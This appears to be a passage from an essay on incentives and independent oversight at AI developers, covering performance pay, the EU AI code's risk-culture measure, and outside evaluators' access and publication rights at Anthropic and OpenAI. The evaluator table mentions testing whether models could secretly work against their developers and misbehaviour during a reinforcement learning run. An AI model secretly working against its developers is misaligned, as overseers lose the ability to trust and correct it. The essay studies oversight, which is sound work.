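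BP made a more radical change in October 2010, when its new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff that safety, compliance and the management of operational risk would be the only basis for performance pay in its operating businesses in the last quarter of the year. This removed the reward for production that had competed with safety. But large accidents are too rare for anyone to tell from a single quarter whether their number had fallen. Staff who expected production to count again in January also had a reason to bring easy safety tasks forward and put off production, just as salespeople move sales across the end of a financial year.

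Research on pay tied to social and environmental goals is more encouraging on average. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that emissions fell and green innovation increased after large US companies adopted such pay. Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023) also found better environmental and social results, though not better financial ones, using data from many countries. However, companies choose when to adopt these schemes and may do so when they already intend to improve. It is also easier to measure a cut in emissions than to tell whether a catastrophe was prevented.

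The targets are often easy to meet. Badawi and Bartlett (2024) found that only about 2% of the large US companies that reported their results had missed all of their social and environmental targets, compared with 22% for financial targets. Perhaps the companies performed unusually well, but boards may also have set low standards or judged generously. If an AI developer's executives nearly always received their safety bonus, it would work like salary and would not change their effort. An outside body could help by setting the target or judging the result, and the developer could delay payment for some years so that harms have time to appear first.

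### The European code's measure on incentives

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusual in addressing staff incentives directly. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter requires them to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that staff who assess and reduce systemic risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Other signs include staff being allowed to challenge decisions and saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. Measure 8.2 asks companies to give the people responsible for these risks enough money, staff and computing power.

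OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

In theory, the measure supports taking testers off launch bonuses and paying risk evaluators in cash. But the code mentions incentives only as an example of a healthy culture, and it does not ban or limit launch bonuses or shares for evaluators. A company could point to its surveys and reporting channels and leave pay unchanged. Regulators would learn more by asking for the bonus terms of everyone who can approve or delay a model. There is no public evidence yet that the measure has changed how any AI developer pays its staff.

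### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can make it riskier to hide a problem. In the earlier example, if evaluators raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 15%, a tester would lose as much by staying silent as by reporting, and the company would no longer have to pay testers to report. Evaluators can also reduce last-minute pressure by examining models during training instead of just before a launch.

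In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thinks competition for staff helps such practices spread. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

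On October 15 Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. The table shows the main terms, based on Anthropic's announcement and thezvi's account of OpenAI's agreements.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, with employee-like access | Its own reports. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions |
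| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
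| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | General lessons. Its detailed findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is useful because OpenAI then loses some credibility by refusing to confirm a finding.

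thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October agree that the company has retreated. OpenAI describes these as first assessments, and plans a longer one with Transluce in early 2027.

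Staff who know that evaluators will leave after six weeks can postpone a questionable decision until the evaluators are gone, a problem that permanent access avoids. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract also has a reason to make the first report lenient. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which is some evidence of its independence.

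Redactions can limit what readers learn from an evaluator's work, even when the evaluator has close access. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and reported on November 5 how quickly the company was improving its models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence may have been valuable to competitors. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment, so it is important that METR can say where it disagrees with a redaction.

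None of these evaluators can stop a launch. Amodei has proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, internal use or further training if they found the risks unacceptable. The company that profits from a launch would then no longer decide whether to relax a launch requirement. But regulators would still depend on information from the developer's own staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could make risk reports hard for a determined company to game. Regulators would therefore need to inspect the underlying tests and talk to the staff who ran them, and those staff would need to be able to answer without risking their bonus or job.
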